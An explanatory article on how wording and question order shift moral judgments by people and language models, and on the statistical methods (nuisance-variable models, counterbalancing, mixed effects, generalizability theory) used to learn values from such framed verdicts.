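# Treating Framing and Order as Nuisance Variables When Learning Moral Values from Judgments

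## What it means to treat wording and order as nuisance variables

Psychologists, pollsters and developers of AI systems often try to learn what people value by asking them to judge cases. The answers depend not only on what happens in a case but also on how the question describes it and what the respondent read just before. One common response is to treat wording and order as nuisance variables, a statistical term for things that affect the data but are not what the analyst wants to learn. For example, a laboratory comparing two fertilizers has to account for differences in sunlight between fields so that it doesn't mistake the effect of sunlight for an effect of the fertilizer. It is less clear whether this approach works for moral judgments, because it assumes that a definite moral judgment remains once the analyst has set aside the effects of wording and order.

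Take a short case. A runaway train will kill five people unless someone flips a switch and sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, put this case and 14 others to 740 adults online. Participants rated their agreement with the statement that turning the train was wrong, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Chance decided whether a participant read "wrong", "morally wrong" or one of six other phrases. Chance also decided whether the switch case came before or after a case in which someone pushes a man in front of the train to save the five. Each participant saw one combination only. Four of the resulting averages are these:

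| Phrase in the question | Switch case first | Switch case last |
|---|---|---|
| "morally wrong" | 3.70 | 4.23 |
| "wrong" | 2.98 | 4.44 |

A learner (a researcher, or an algorithm that trains on such data) who wants to know how wrong people think it is to turn the train needs a single number but has four different averages. Each average comes from roughly 45 people whose ratings varied a lot, so the gap of 0.72 between the two phrases in the left-hand column could easily be chance. The evidence for an effect of order is much stronger. Across all three train cases and all phrases, the mean rating was 3.73 when the switch case came first and 4.90 when it came last.

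A verdict is one answer to one moral question, from a person or a model, under one presentation, so the table holds averages of verdicts. An order effect is a change in verdict caused by the sequence of cases, questions or answer options. Framing is harder to define. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, complain that the literature has no single good definition, and they count any measurable influence of a change in linguistic structure or content as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, uses the narrower sense common in moral psychology, which covers only morally irrelevant differences in presentation. Using the narrow sense requires first deciding which differences are irrelevant. Here framing means how a question describes a case or asks about it, as opposed to what happens in the case. People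 can still disagree about whether a particular difference is only framing.

### The basic model

The nuisance-variable approach comes down to an equation. For case $c$, wording $w$ and order $o$:

$$Y_{cwo} = m_c + a_w + b_o + (ma)_{cw} + (mb)_{co} + (ab)_{wo} + \varepsilon$$

A verdict $Y$ is the sum of the moral content of the case $m_c$, an effect of the wording, an effect of the order, their pairwise interactions and random noise. (A full version adds a term for case, wording and order together.) The learner observes $Y$ and must estimate $m_c$. In the table above, the overall average is 3.84. Order moves a rating up or down by 0.50, wording by 0.13, and the particular pairing of wording and order by 0.23. The rating for "morally wrong" with the switch case first is therefore 3.84 − 0.50 + 0.13 + 0.23 = 3.70. The learner needs several cases to tell whether the 0.13 belongs to the phrase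 in general or to the phrase as applied to trains.

The distinction matters because most of the errors come from the interaction between content and wording, where a change of wording affects some cases more than others. Suppose a new wording adds one point to every case's rating, where higher is worse. Case A goes from 3 to 4 and case B from 5 to 6, so B is still worse by the same margin. A learner that only has to rank acts by how bad people think they are can ignore the wording. Now suppose the new wording adds three points to A and nothing to B. A is then at 6 and B at 5, a reversal that more data in the original wording would not have revealed.

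Something similar happened with the train cases. Participants who saw the switch case first and read the word "wrong" gave pushing the man an average rating of 5.53 and flipping the switch 2.98, a gap of 2.55 points. Among those who read "blameworthy" in the same order, the averages were 3.98 and 3.30, and O'Hara and colleagues found no significant difference among the train cases. A learner who had asked about blame would have concluded that people see little moral difference between pushing and switching. The researchers suspect that blame and wrongness are different judgments. If so, it is a mistake to treat the difference between the two words as a nuisance.

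Overall, they are not very concerned about wording. They found small effects, and none for cases of deceit or drunk driving. They also note that wording did not push ratings across the midpoint of the scale, so it changed how strongly people disapproved but not whether they did. That holds for the averages over groups of cases, but not for one of the cases where they report an interaction. Ratings of sloppy eating of strange food in public averaged 5.52 when the question left out "morally" and 4.44 when it included it, which are on opposite sides of the midpoint of 5. For the same behavior in private, the adverb made a difference of only 0.35.

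Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives nearly the same equation for language models that rate texts, with terms for the item, the prompt wording and the interaction of the two. The formula for the error of an average divides the wording's variance component (the share of variation due to wording) by the number of wordings, not the number of items. Rating ten thousand cases with a single wording therefore doesn't reduce this error, but it does narrow the ordinary confidence interval, which may be centered on the wrong value. How much this matters depends on the data. In one of Messing's applications, safety ratings, the prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of rating model accounted for 43.8%. Messing also requires that all the wordings measure the same construct,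 a condition that "wrong" and "blameworthy" probably fail.

### Three kinds of presentation change

The case for ignoring a change in presentation is much stronger for some kinds of change than for others. Surface edits alter details that nobody thinks matter, such as the weather or a stray sentence. Logically equivalent redescriptions state the same facts in other terms. Other changes look like rephrasing but may add information.

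van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tried all of these on 2,939 personal disputes from an internet forum, with four language models as judges. Their measure was the flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes when only the presentation changes. Surface edits gave a flip rate of 7.5%. The models also disagreed with themselves on unaltered text: in 8.3% of cases, three repeat runs did not all match. On that comparison surface edits look no worse than noise.

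This comparison makes the models look slightly more robust than they are, though. A case counts as noisy if any of three runs differs from the others, but a flip requires one new verdict to differ from the majority of three. With two possible verdicts, chance produces flips only one to two thirds as often as noisy cases, so noise alone would produce flip rates of perhaps 3 to 5.5%. Even without this correction, GPT-4.1, the steadiest of the four models, had a flip rate of 7.3% and a self-disagreement rate of 3.9%. Surface edits therefore probably change some verdicts, but not many.

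Redescription had a much larger effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the disputes in the third person, 27.3% of verdicts flipped, and a first-person version without the forum's idiom flipped 21.3%. Newer models have since replaced all four judges, so the exact rates may be out of date. Redescription also affects people's judgments. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave half their participants dilemmas worded in terms of killing and half dilemmas worded in terms of saving, with identical outcomes. Demaree-Cotton reports that more people agreed with diverting the trolley when the question was worded as saving the five than when it was worded as killing the one.

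Readers can draw different conclusions from logically equivalent sentences. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about a study that found boys and girls performed equally well in mathematics. Those who read that girls do just as well as boys tended to think boys were naturally better at it, while those who read that boys do just as well as girls tended to think girls were. The two sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances, but speakers usually have a reason for choosing one group as the standard of comparison, and readers pick up on that. The two descriptions in the disease problem, the most famous equivalent pair, may also convey different information.

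When a change may add information, a stable verdict is not clearly desirable. van Nuenen and Sachdeva inserted lines in which the narrator admits to having reacted this way before, or reports that most friends think the reaction was excessive. These and similar cues flipped 10.8% of verdicts. A history of such behavior is evidence, and a judge can reasonably take it into account. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tests the opposite case by rewording moral scenarios so that most of the words stay the same but the meaning changes. A good judge ought to change the verdict in these cases, and the paper predicted that people's ratings would move more than those of language models. The flip rate measures only steadiness, since a judge who answers "not wrong" to everything has a flip rate of zero.

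The flip rate is also harder to observe in people, since most experiments show each participant only one framing. Demaree-Cotton proposes estimating it from the difference between groups. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man selling his car lies about a defect to a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of the participants who read the stranger version first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton infers that a random participant had a 22% chance of judging differently under the other order. That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody moves against the trend. If some people do, the same percentages allow a flip rate as high as 46%. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to stand without independent support.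 Demaree-Cotton replies that this depends on how often framing changes the verdict, not just on whether it has an effect.

### Randomization and counterbalancing

Experimenters have two standard defenses. Randomization lets chance decide which respondent gets which presentation. Counterbalancing shows each order equally often. Both protect comparisons.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much worse people find pushing the man than flipping the switch, and always asks about the switch first. With the word "wrong", the data of O'Hara and colleagues give a gap of 2.55 points. A colleague who always asks about the push first gets a gap of 1.10, because the push scores about the same in either position while the switch's rating rises from 2.98 to 4.44 when it comes second. Neither researcher can separate the effect of a case's content from the effect of its position. A third researcher, who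 gives each order to half the participants, gets a gap of about 1.8 that favors neither order. This figure still includes the order effect, because every participant answered under one order or the other and 1.8 is the midpoint between two groups who differed.

With two presentation effects the same idea needs a grid, and Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, works one through on a task with no moral content. A small language model read two notes that recommended different words, say Agile and Waterfall, and had to pick one. One note was the older and the other the more recent. Fitch varied which note came first and which word the recent note recommended, which makes four cells. Write $b$ for the model's built-in liking for Waterfall, $f$ for the pull of the recent note and $s$ for the pull of whatever comes last. The model's preference for Waterfall in the four cells is then

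$$e_1 = b+f+s,\quad e_2 = b+f-s,\quad e_3 = b-f-s,\quad e_4 = b-f+s.$$

Adding the first two, subtracting the others, and dividing by four leaves only $f$. If Fitch had only swapped the order of the notes, using $e_1$ and $e_2$, the average would have been $b+f$, and a preference for the word would have looked like an effect of the source.

The position effect cancels only in that average, and its size varied widely between templates. The model favored the first note under all ten templates that Fitch tried, but swapping the notes changed the odds of its choice by a factor of about 1.4 under one template and 5.9 under another. Fitch tested one model on 13 pairs of words, so the range itself means little. The variation does show that a counterbalanced result can be specific to the template that produced it, and that balancing order doesn't determine which wordings the result should hold for.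 The learner has to choose that set, the universe of framings.

### Verdicts as training data

Developers commonly fit language models to human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. They then tune the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is fitted to $Y$, the sum in the equation above, rather than to its separate terms. If all raters saw the same wording, the training signal therefore includes the effect of that wording along with the moral content.

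Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should check whether ratings reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. A rater who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, which is worth learning, or may be responding to surface wording and presentation order, which a model should not learn. To help tell these cases apart, Ghafouri and colleagues want datasets to include the same item in varied wording and random order. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's harm label changed for 18.6% of prompts, so the labels evidently depend a great deal on who counts as consistent. The filtered labels may not be closer to what people value, because the inconsistent raters may be the ones who noticed that a prompt was hard.

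The question raters are asked is itself a framing. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) points out that raters are asked which response is better, not which is worse, and suggests that this may make reward models more sensitive to differences among good things than among bad ones. Developers can also use framing deliberately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), one rewritten question produced data from which an algorithm learned a better-aligned reward function, but another gave no consistent improvement.

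A learner whose verdicts disagree across framings can select one framing, average over many, or keep only what all of them agree on. In the switch case, selecting might mean using only the answers to the "wrong" wording, asked before any other train case. This gives 2.98, but the choice of framing needs a justification. Averaging the four cells gives 3.84, but the mix needs a justification too, since the average would rise if more of the cells had the switch case last. Keeping only the agreement avoids the need for either justification but yields less. All four averages are below 5, so under every one of these presentations people on average lean against calling it wrong to turn the train, but this method leaves open by how much. For the person eating sloppily in public, the average is 5.52 under one phrasing and 4.44 under the other, so the method does not even show which way people lean.

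## The disease problem and the search for a neutral description

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Some participants read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving no one. Others read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D had a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that 600 would. Programs A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D. Nevertheless, 72% of those who read about saving lives chose A, while only 22% of those who read about deaths chose C.

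Large majorities choose to save 200 people for certain under one wording of the problem and to gamble on saving everyone under the other. A learner that averages the two results gets 47% for the certain option, a nearly even split that neither group showed. A canonical description would be more useful, meaning a single wording of the case under which people's answers count as their judgment. One might think that both wordings are slanted and that a neutral one lies somewhere between them.

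Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, sets out the leading explanation of the reversal, Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. On this theory people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1 and a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so A is better. On the side of losses, 400 certain deaths come to −20.0 and a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths comes to −16.3, so D is better. People reverse their choice because one wording makes them count from 600 deaths and the other from none. Prospect theory predicts what they will choose from each starting point, but it gives a learner no reason to prefer one starting point to the other. (Some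 philosophers suspect that the distinction between killing and letting die also depends on what people count as a loss.)

### Framing and the reliability of moral judgments

The 1981 result is much larger than the usual effect. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared a positive with a negative description of the same case. When different people read the two descriptions, the average effect was d = 0.50, or half a standard deviation. If opinion is about evenly divided, this corresponds to 61% of one group and 39% of the other choosing the same option. The same conversion gives about d = 1.2 for Tversky and Kahneman's percentages.

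Even 0.50 is probably too high. Small studies with weak effects were largely missing from the published literature, and a suspicious number of results were at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this by adding hypothetical missing studies until the results were symmetrical around their average. This required 93 studies and reduced the effect to 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%. The effect did not disappear, but its true size is uncertain because the correction depends on a guess about what the missing studies would have found.

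It is also debatable how much of this evidence concerns moral judgment. Of 243 effect sizes in one of their comparisons, 116 came from the original disease problem and another 91 from modified versions of it. Demaree-Cotton leaves the problem out of her survey because it asks people to choose a program, which is different from judging that the program is morally right. McDonald and colleagues also say they exclude studies that ask only for a choice or a preference, but they count a medical decision made on behalf of someone else as a moral judgment. Framing also had an effect in scenarios where no human lives were at risk. The uncorrected effect there was 0.43, not significantly different from the rest, though it was based on only 25 effect sizes.

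Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, bases his argument against moral intuitionists on such results. Intuitionists hold that some moral judgments need no support from other beliefs. But redescribing an act cannot change whether it is right. If someone would call the act wrong under one description and not wrong under an equivalent one, one of those judgments is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which.

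Demaree-Cotton replies by calculating that, across the studies with a significant framing effect, on average 80% of participants would have given the same verdict under the other framing. The remaining 20% is well below the 45% probability of error in Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of a belief that is too unreliable.

McDonald and colleagues correctly object that the difference between two groups is not the probability that a randomly chosen person's judgment depends on the frame. As in the car-sale experiment, the percentages give only a minimum, and in the disease problem the flip rate could be anywhere from 50% to 94%. The difference also doesn't show whether a few people are very susceptible or everyone is slightly so. To find out, researchers have to show both versions to the same people, which only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis did. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*,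 Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of moral framing effect this way and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

Demaree-Cotton's calculation also has a flaw that weakens her own case. She treats the flip rate as the probability of error, but when there are two possible answers, a person who flips is right under one of the two frames. If both frames are equally common, a flip rate of 20% implies only a 10% chance of error from framing. (The 80% who don't flip may also be wrong, under both frames.) For the disease problem, the same reasoning gives an error rate between 25% and 47%, which may or may not reach Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%. For the corrected average effect, a gap of about ten points, the minimum error rate is only 5%. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is therefore much stronger for the disease problem than for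 moral judgments in general.

Even in the disease problem, switching programs when the framing changes is a mistake only if one program is better. Both have an expected 200 survivors, so someone who cares only about the expected number can pick either program under each framing without contradiction.

Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that people may keep the same intuition under a different framing but hold it more or less strongly. This matters for an algorithm that trains on ratings, because it learns the strength of the intuition as well as the verdict.

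### Stating both numbers

In the two certain options, "200 people will be saved" omits what happens to the other 400, and "400 people will die" omits what happens to the other 200. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people read such statements as lower bounds, so that "200" means "at least 200". A reader who takes it this way might expect 250 survivors under Program A, which is more than the gamble offers on average. A reader who takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400 might expect only 150 survivors under Program C, which is fewer than the gamble offers on average. Both readers would then be choosing sensibly between programs that differ, so their choices would not show a framing effect.

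An obvious remedy is to state both numbers. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, cites eight earlier papers for the claim that this typically eliminates the effect. If that were right, the complete description would be an excellent candidate for the canonical one. Readers would give the same answer whether the question was worded in terms of saving or dying, because they would have all the facts.

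DeKay and his collaborators have spent several years testing claims of this kind across many descriptions. *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* (2022) introduced a method in which researchers run many tiny studies drawn from a much larger collection of possible versions of a problem, so the result applies to the collection rather than to one wording. In three metastudies with 2,338 participants in total, the framing effect persisted across most of the features that varied. It was up to twice as large when the certain option became slightly risky, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts.

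DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, then took the descriptions apart. A description of an option can include its good aspect, its bad aspect or both. With two options, that makes nine combinations in terms of saving and nine in terms of dying. Pairing each of the former with each of the latter gives 81 possible framing effects, of which the 1981 experiment tested one. These are some of the others, with the results that earlier studies had typically found:

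| Certain option (saving / dying) | Parts of the gamble included | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 saved / 400 die | both outcomes | usual effect |
| 400 not saved / 200 do not die | both outcomes | reversed |
| 200 saved / 400 die | only "none saved" / only "none die" | larger |
| 200 saved / 400 die | only "600 saved" / only "600 die" | none |
| both numbers / both numbers | both outcomes | none |

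DeKay and Dou predict this pattern with simple arithmetic. An option scores +1 if its description includes only the good aspect, −1 if it includes only the bad one and 0 if it includes both. The gamble's score minus the certain option's score predicts how attractive the gamble will be. In the original problem, this is 0 − 1 = −1 when the options are about saving lives and 0 − (−1) = +1 when they are about deaths, so people should avoid the gamble in the first case and take it in the second. The prediction depends only on which aspects are left out, so leaving out the opposite ones, as in the second row, reverses both the signs and the effect. When the descriptions are complete, both scores are 0 and the effect should vanish.

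DeKay and Dou tried all 18 combinations on 906 people online and 521 students. The scores predicted the choices well, and the effect grew, shrank or reversed depending on the pairing. However, some framing effect remained after they allowed for the scores, even among people who had read complete descriptions of both options, where it should have been zero. An earlier reanalysis may help explain why others had missed this. In *Is the Risky-Choice Framing Effect an Artifact of Mismatched Options?*, Dou and DeKay (2019) made a similar adjustment to comparisons from previous studies and found that the remaining effect was small and not significant. In their own experiment, which used a fuller set of comparisons, the remaining effect was large, so conclusions about framing depend on which framings researchers include.

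Only 97 people had seen the complete descriptions, so DeKay was suspicious of the result and repeated the experiment. He recruited 1,943 Americans and kept 1,697 after excluding those who, for example, rushed or contradicted themselves. The sample resembled the US adult population in most respects, but it had too many college graduates. He also randomized which program came first, because the earlier experiment had always listed the certain option first, which can enlarge the effect. This time 477 people read complete descriptions, and the effect persisted at about half the size of the standard effect.

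That counts against Mandel's explanation as a full account of the original effect, though the explanation may still account for part of it. If at least 200 of the 600 people are saved and at least 400 are not, then the numbers must be exactly 200 and 400, and people can't read them as more hopeful or gloomier than that.

One possible cause is that complete descriptions still differ in their words. In the saving version, 200 people are saved and 400 are not saved. In the dying version, 200 do not die and 400 die. Each version has one plain term and one negation. If "not saved" sounds less bad than "die", and "not die" sounds less good than "saved", then the saving version still sounds better overall. Of the theories DeKay compared, only one accounts for the results in all three samples, and it is built on this idea. It gives negations a reduced weight $f$, where $f = 1$ means that "not saved"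 counts as fully as "die". The predicted effect for complete descriptions is then $1 - f$ times the standard effect, so a weight of about one half would produce the effect DeKay found. But he devised this version after the first experiments, and a new parameter makes a theory easier to fit.

Stating both numbers therefore makes the verdict depend less on the frame, but it does not make the description neutral. A learner who has to use the disease problem should probably still state both, since this removes about half of the effect and rules out some misreadings. It is less certain how far the result applies to moral cases, because each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and only the first concerned human lives.

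A description could use a plain term for each outcome, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 will die", though none of DeKay's 18 combinations does this. This mixed statement would pass the test only because it has no counterpart in the other frame to compare it with. The writer would also still have to decide whether to mention the survivors or the dead first, and whether to say the survivors will be "saved", which suggests that they would otherwise have died, or will simply "live".

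### Short descriptions and descriptions people choose

Another proposal is to make the description as short as possible and leave out anything that might sway the reader. In the table above, shortening the gamble sometimes removed the effect, but made it larger when the writer kept only the outcome in which no one is saved or no one dies. Brevity alone doesn't determine which half of the gamble to drop, or whether to describe people as saved or dying, unless the learner counts words. "400 people will die" is one word shorter than "200 people will be saved", but that is no reason to think the 22% is closer to what people value than the 72%.

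It seems more respectful of the respondents to let them describe the case themselves. But a speaker's choice of words carries information, as with the sentences about boys and girls in mathematics. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie therefore distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence, which also requires that the descriptions give a listener the same evidence about everything relevant to the choice. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments behind this distinction. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full. In another study, participants reporting a research team's record to a manager were more likely to count its successes if the team was strong. A manager who funds a team more generously after hearing about its successes is therefore responding to evidence about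 what the speaker thinks of the team.

In the disease problem, for example, a person who already leans towards the certain program might describe it as saving 200 people. That description would be useful evidence of the person's attitude, but not a neutral starting point for measuring it. When someone else supplies the description, a listener might hear a recommendation in it. In an experiment the recommendation is spurious, because experimenters assign the frame at random, but participants can't know that. In the basic model, part of the apparent effect of wording $a_w$ would then be a response to a different case $m_c$, and averaging over wordings would mix the answers to two questions.

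It is not clear that this happens in the disease problem, because both programs come in the same frame. Someone who describes both in terms of saving lives isn't obviously recommending the certain one. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established such a link for choices between risky options. Their account is better supported for single attributes, such as a treatment's 85% survival rate or 15% mortality rate. They are also unconvinced by Mandel's reading of "200" as "at least 200", because similar framing effects occur with monetary gambles, where that reading is implausible.

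### Letting people see both frames

Kahneman later proposed that the people making the choice should consider both versions of the problem and decide for themselves whether the differences justify different answers. The answer they give after this comparison is an obvious candidate for the canonical one, since they have seen how the framing affects them and corrected for it. Kahneman and Tversky believed that people who answered inconsistently wanted to be consistent, but reported only anecdotal evidence for this.

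The data are less encouraging. In two experiments by Deborah Frisch, 69% and 47% of the participants who had shown a framing effect on the disease problem said afterwards that the two versions called for the same treatment. The others saw nothing wrong with answering differently. McKenzie and colleagues had participants read both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. The certain program got 71% of the choices when the description was about saving and 55% when it was about dying, and about 20% of participants showed a framing effect across their own two answers. (The difference between the percentages is 16 points, so Demaree-Cotton's method would have come close here. People who remember their previous answer may try to stick to it, however, which would make the 20% too low.)

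The researchers then showed participants the two versions side by side and asked how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4, and 1.3 among those who had shown a framing effect. Ratings hardly changed after participants read one argument that only outcomes and probabilities matter and another that people can reasonably see the same problem from several perspectives. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments, so they may not represent people who found the material confusing.

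Reflection thus leads many people, but not everyone, to a single verdict. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that some of the rest have incomplete preferences, meaning that their values don't rank the two programs. An experimenter could in principle distinguish this from exact indifference by having the certain program save 201 people instead of 200. A person who had been exactly indifferent would now choose the certain program under either description, because any improvement breaks a tie. A person whose values were imprecise, or who was torn between rescuing some people for certain and giving everyone a chance, might still choose either program. If some people's preferences are incomplete, a better description would not uncover a preference between the original programs, because they wouldn't have one.

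### What could justify selecting a frame

Economists have the same difficulty when they use people's choices to decide which policies would benefit them. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's cautious approach to behavioral welfare economics, the branch of the field that deals with inconsistent choices, does not rank options when people's choices between them conflict across frames. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck ask what an analyst would need to go further. Selecting one frame requires an independent reason to think that choices made under it reveal what people value. Neutral-sounding wording is not enough, and neither is a verdict that seems sensible, because a learner who appeals to such a verdict already claims to know the answer.

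Better understanding would be such a reason. If follow-up questions showed that readers of one version often got the number of survivors wrong while readers of the other got it right, a learner could reasonably trust the second group's judgments. This check helps against misreadings like the one Mandel describes, but not against an effect that persists when people know both numbers.

Other tests are possible, and they don't always agree. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of identifying choices that people could improve on: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether the same pattern of choice appears in a related task where it is objectively a mistake. In experiments on risky choices, the three methods picked out different choices as improvable and had conflicting implications for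 which attitudes to risk were legitimate. A learner who uses one such test to select a frame therefore has to defend the test as well.

Goldin and Reck's alternative starts with the people who choose the same way under both frames. If nobody in the disease problem moves against the trend, 22% of people choose the certain program under either description, 28% choose the gamble under either description, and 50% follow the frame. Among the consistent half, 22 out of 50, or 44%, prefer the certain program. To extend this figure to everyone, the learner must assume that people who follow the frame have the same values, on average, as people who don't. They may not, because a person with a strong view about gambling with lives is probably harder to sway. Without that assumption, and if everyone has a preference, the share who prefer the certain program could be anything from 22% to 72%, the two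 percentages that Tversky and Kahneman found under the two frames.

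## Fifteen research teams and the variance due to wording

A learner who can't justify choosing one description of a case can use several and average the results. But if one researcher writes ten versions of a dilemma, they will probably be similar. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, avoided this by having other people write the materials.

Fifteen teams of researchers worked on five research questions, with up to 13 teams writing materials for each. Three questions were about moral judgment. One asked whether people think better or worse of someone who keeps working despite not needing the money. Another asked whether people object to performance-enhancing drugs in sport more because the league bans them or because the law does. The third asked whether happiness is related to judging acts by moral rules rather than by their consequences. The other two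 were about trust in negotiators who make extreme offers and about whether people admit to automatic prejudice. An unpublished study had already found an effect for each question, but the teams writing new materials didn't know in which direction. In total, the teams produced 64 sets of materials, including the five original ones.

Landy and colleagues tested all of these on 7,500 people in the United States and then on a second sample of about the same size. They randomly assigned each participant one team's materials for each question, so differences between the participants can't explain differences between the results. Materials from different teams gave statistically significant effects in opposite directions for four of the five questions in the first sample and for three in the second. Even the narrowest range of results they found, for the question about drugs, ran from d = −0.37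 to d = 0.26.

If none of 13 versions had a real effect, chance would produce significant results in both directions only about 7% of the time. The effects of the 64 sets of materials also correlated at 0.92 between the two samples, so most of the differences between versions were stable. The overall results were similar without the 18 sets that independent scientists had rated as least informative, so poor materials don't seem to explain the differences either.

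All five original findings held up when Landy and colleagues reused the original materials, but only two held up across all the versions: extreme offers reduce trust, and people praise needless work. The original study of prejudice asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I sometimes have prejudiced feelings", and most did. Landy and colleagues suspect that qualifiers like "sometimes" made the statements easy to agree with. Repeating the study with the same statements would probably have kept confirming the finding.

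The study overstates the effect of wording because the teams also chose different scenarios, response scales and comparison groups. But it may understate how much versions can differ, because all the materials had to fit into a short online survey and the organizers recruited the teams through their own professional networks.

### Treating wordings as a sample

For the question about needless work, the average effect in the first sample was d = 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.50). The true effects of the different versions had an estimated variance of 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.30). If these effects follow a bell curve, about one version in seven would make people think worse of the person who keeps working, even with unlimited participants.

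If only one team had run its study, with 300 people in each of two conditions, the usual margin of error would be about ±0.16, which accounts for the choice of participants but not the choice of materials. Accounting for both would widen it to ±0.61. Doubling the number of participants would only reduce this to ±0.60, while adding a second team's version would reduce it to ±0.43.

A mixed-effects model includes both kinds of uncertainty. For person $p$, dilemma $d$ and wording $w$, a simple one is

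$$Y_{pdw} = \mu + \pi_p + \delta_d + \omega_{dw} + \varepsilon_{pdw}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\pi_p$ is how harshly the person judges in general, $\delta_d$ is how bad people find the dilemma, $\omega_{dw}$ is the effect of this wording of it, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else, including the person's particular reaction to the dilemma. The model treats people, dilemmas and wordings as random samples from larger populations and estimates how much each varies. An analyst can instead treat a factor as fixed, which means that the conclusions apply only to the particular wordings or dilemmas in the study.

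Researchers overstate their certainty when they treat wordings as fixed and then draw general conclusions. The psychologist Herbert Clark criticized research on language for this in 1973. An experimenter who finds that people read some nouns faster than some verbs has learned about those words, but must treat them as a sample to conclude anything about nouns and verbs in general. In 2012 Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed that social psychologists often made the same mistake with their stimuli and that it could produce many false positives. Tal Yarkoni later extended the argument to almost everything that experimenters hold constant, and concluded that many claims in psychology go far beyond what the statistics support.

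Critics such as Daniël Lakens have replied that an experiment often tests a theory's prediction and doesn't have to estimate an average over all possible stimuli. That is a reasonable defense of some experiments, but it doesn't help a learner who wants to estimate how wrong people think an act is. A more serious objection is that nobody has a list of all possible wordings from which to draw a random sample. Small samples also give imprecise estimates of the variance. With 13 versions, the confidence interval around the estimate of 0.09 ran from 0.04 to 0.26.

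Researchers can vary the stories instead of paraphrasing them. In *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments and Decision Processes*, Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2022) had 80 psychology students read 60 short stories and assign penalty tokens to the main character. In one story, Cindy orders a cocktail for a friend who has to drive home. Its six versions differ in whether Cindy thinks the drink contains alcohol, whether her friend has an accident and whether the drink caused it. These differences are in content, not framing. Each student read one version of each story.

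This gives up to 4,800 judgments, but 80 of them are about Cindy's cocktail and may share the quirks of that story, so Gaboriaud and colleagues treated both the stories and the students as random samples. An earlier study without mixed models found that the effect of intent on punishment depended on whether the character caused the harm. Gaboriaud and colleagues found this again, which is some reason to expect it in new stories. Their design doesn't make the verdict on Cindy more accurate, because each version of her story has only one wording.

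### Predicting the gain from more wordings

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, uses estimates of variance to plan better studies. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992) explains it with an invented writing test. The examiner wants to know how well different people write, so people are the object of measurement, meaning what the scores should distinguish. Essay topics and raters are sources of error.

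The examiner first runs a study in which several raters read several essays by each person, and estimates the variance components. In Brennan's example, the variance between people is 0.25. The largest source of error, at 0.15, is that some people do better on one topic and some on another. Raters' disagreements about who writes better contribute only 0.04. When the examiner averages over several topics or raters, the corresponding error variance shrinks in proportion to their number. The quality of a design is then

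$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{\text{variance of the object of measurement}}{\text{variance of the object of measurement} + \text{error variance of the average}}$$

A coefficient of 1 would mean that another sample of topics and raters would give exactly the same scores. The examiner can use the formula to compare designs without running them. For example, the coefficient is 0.64 if one rater reads four essays by each person, but 0.50 if four raters read the same single essay by each person, although both designs require four readings per person.

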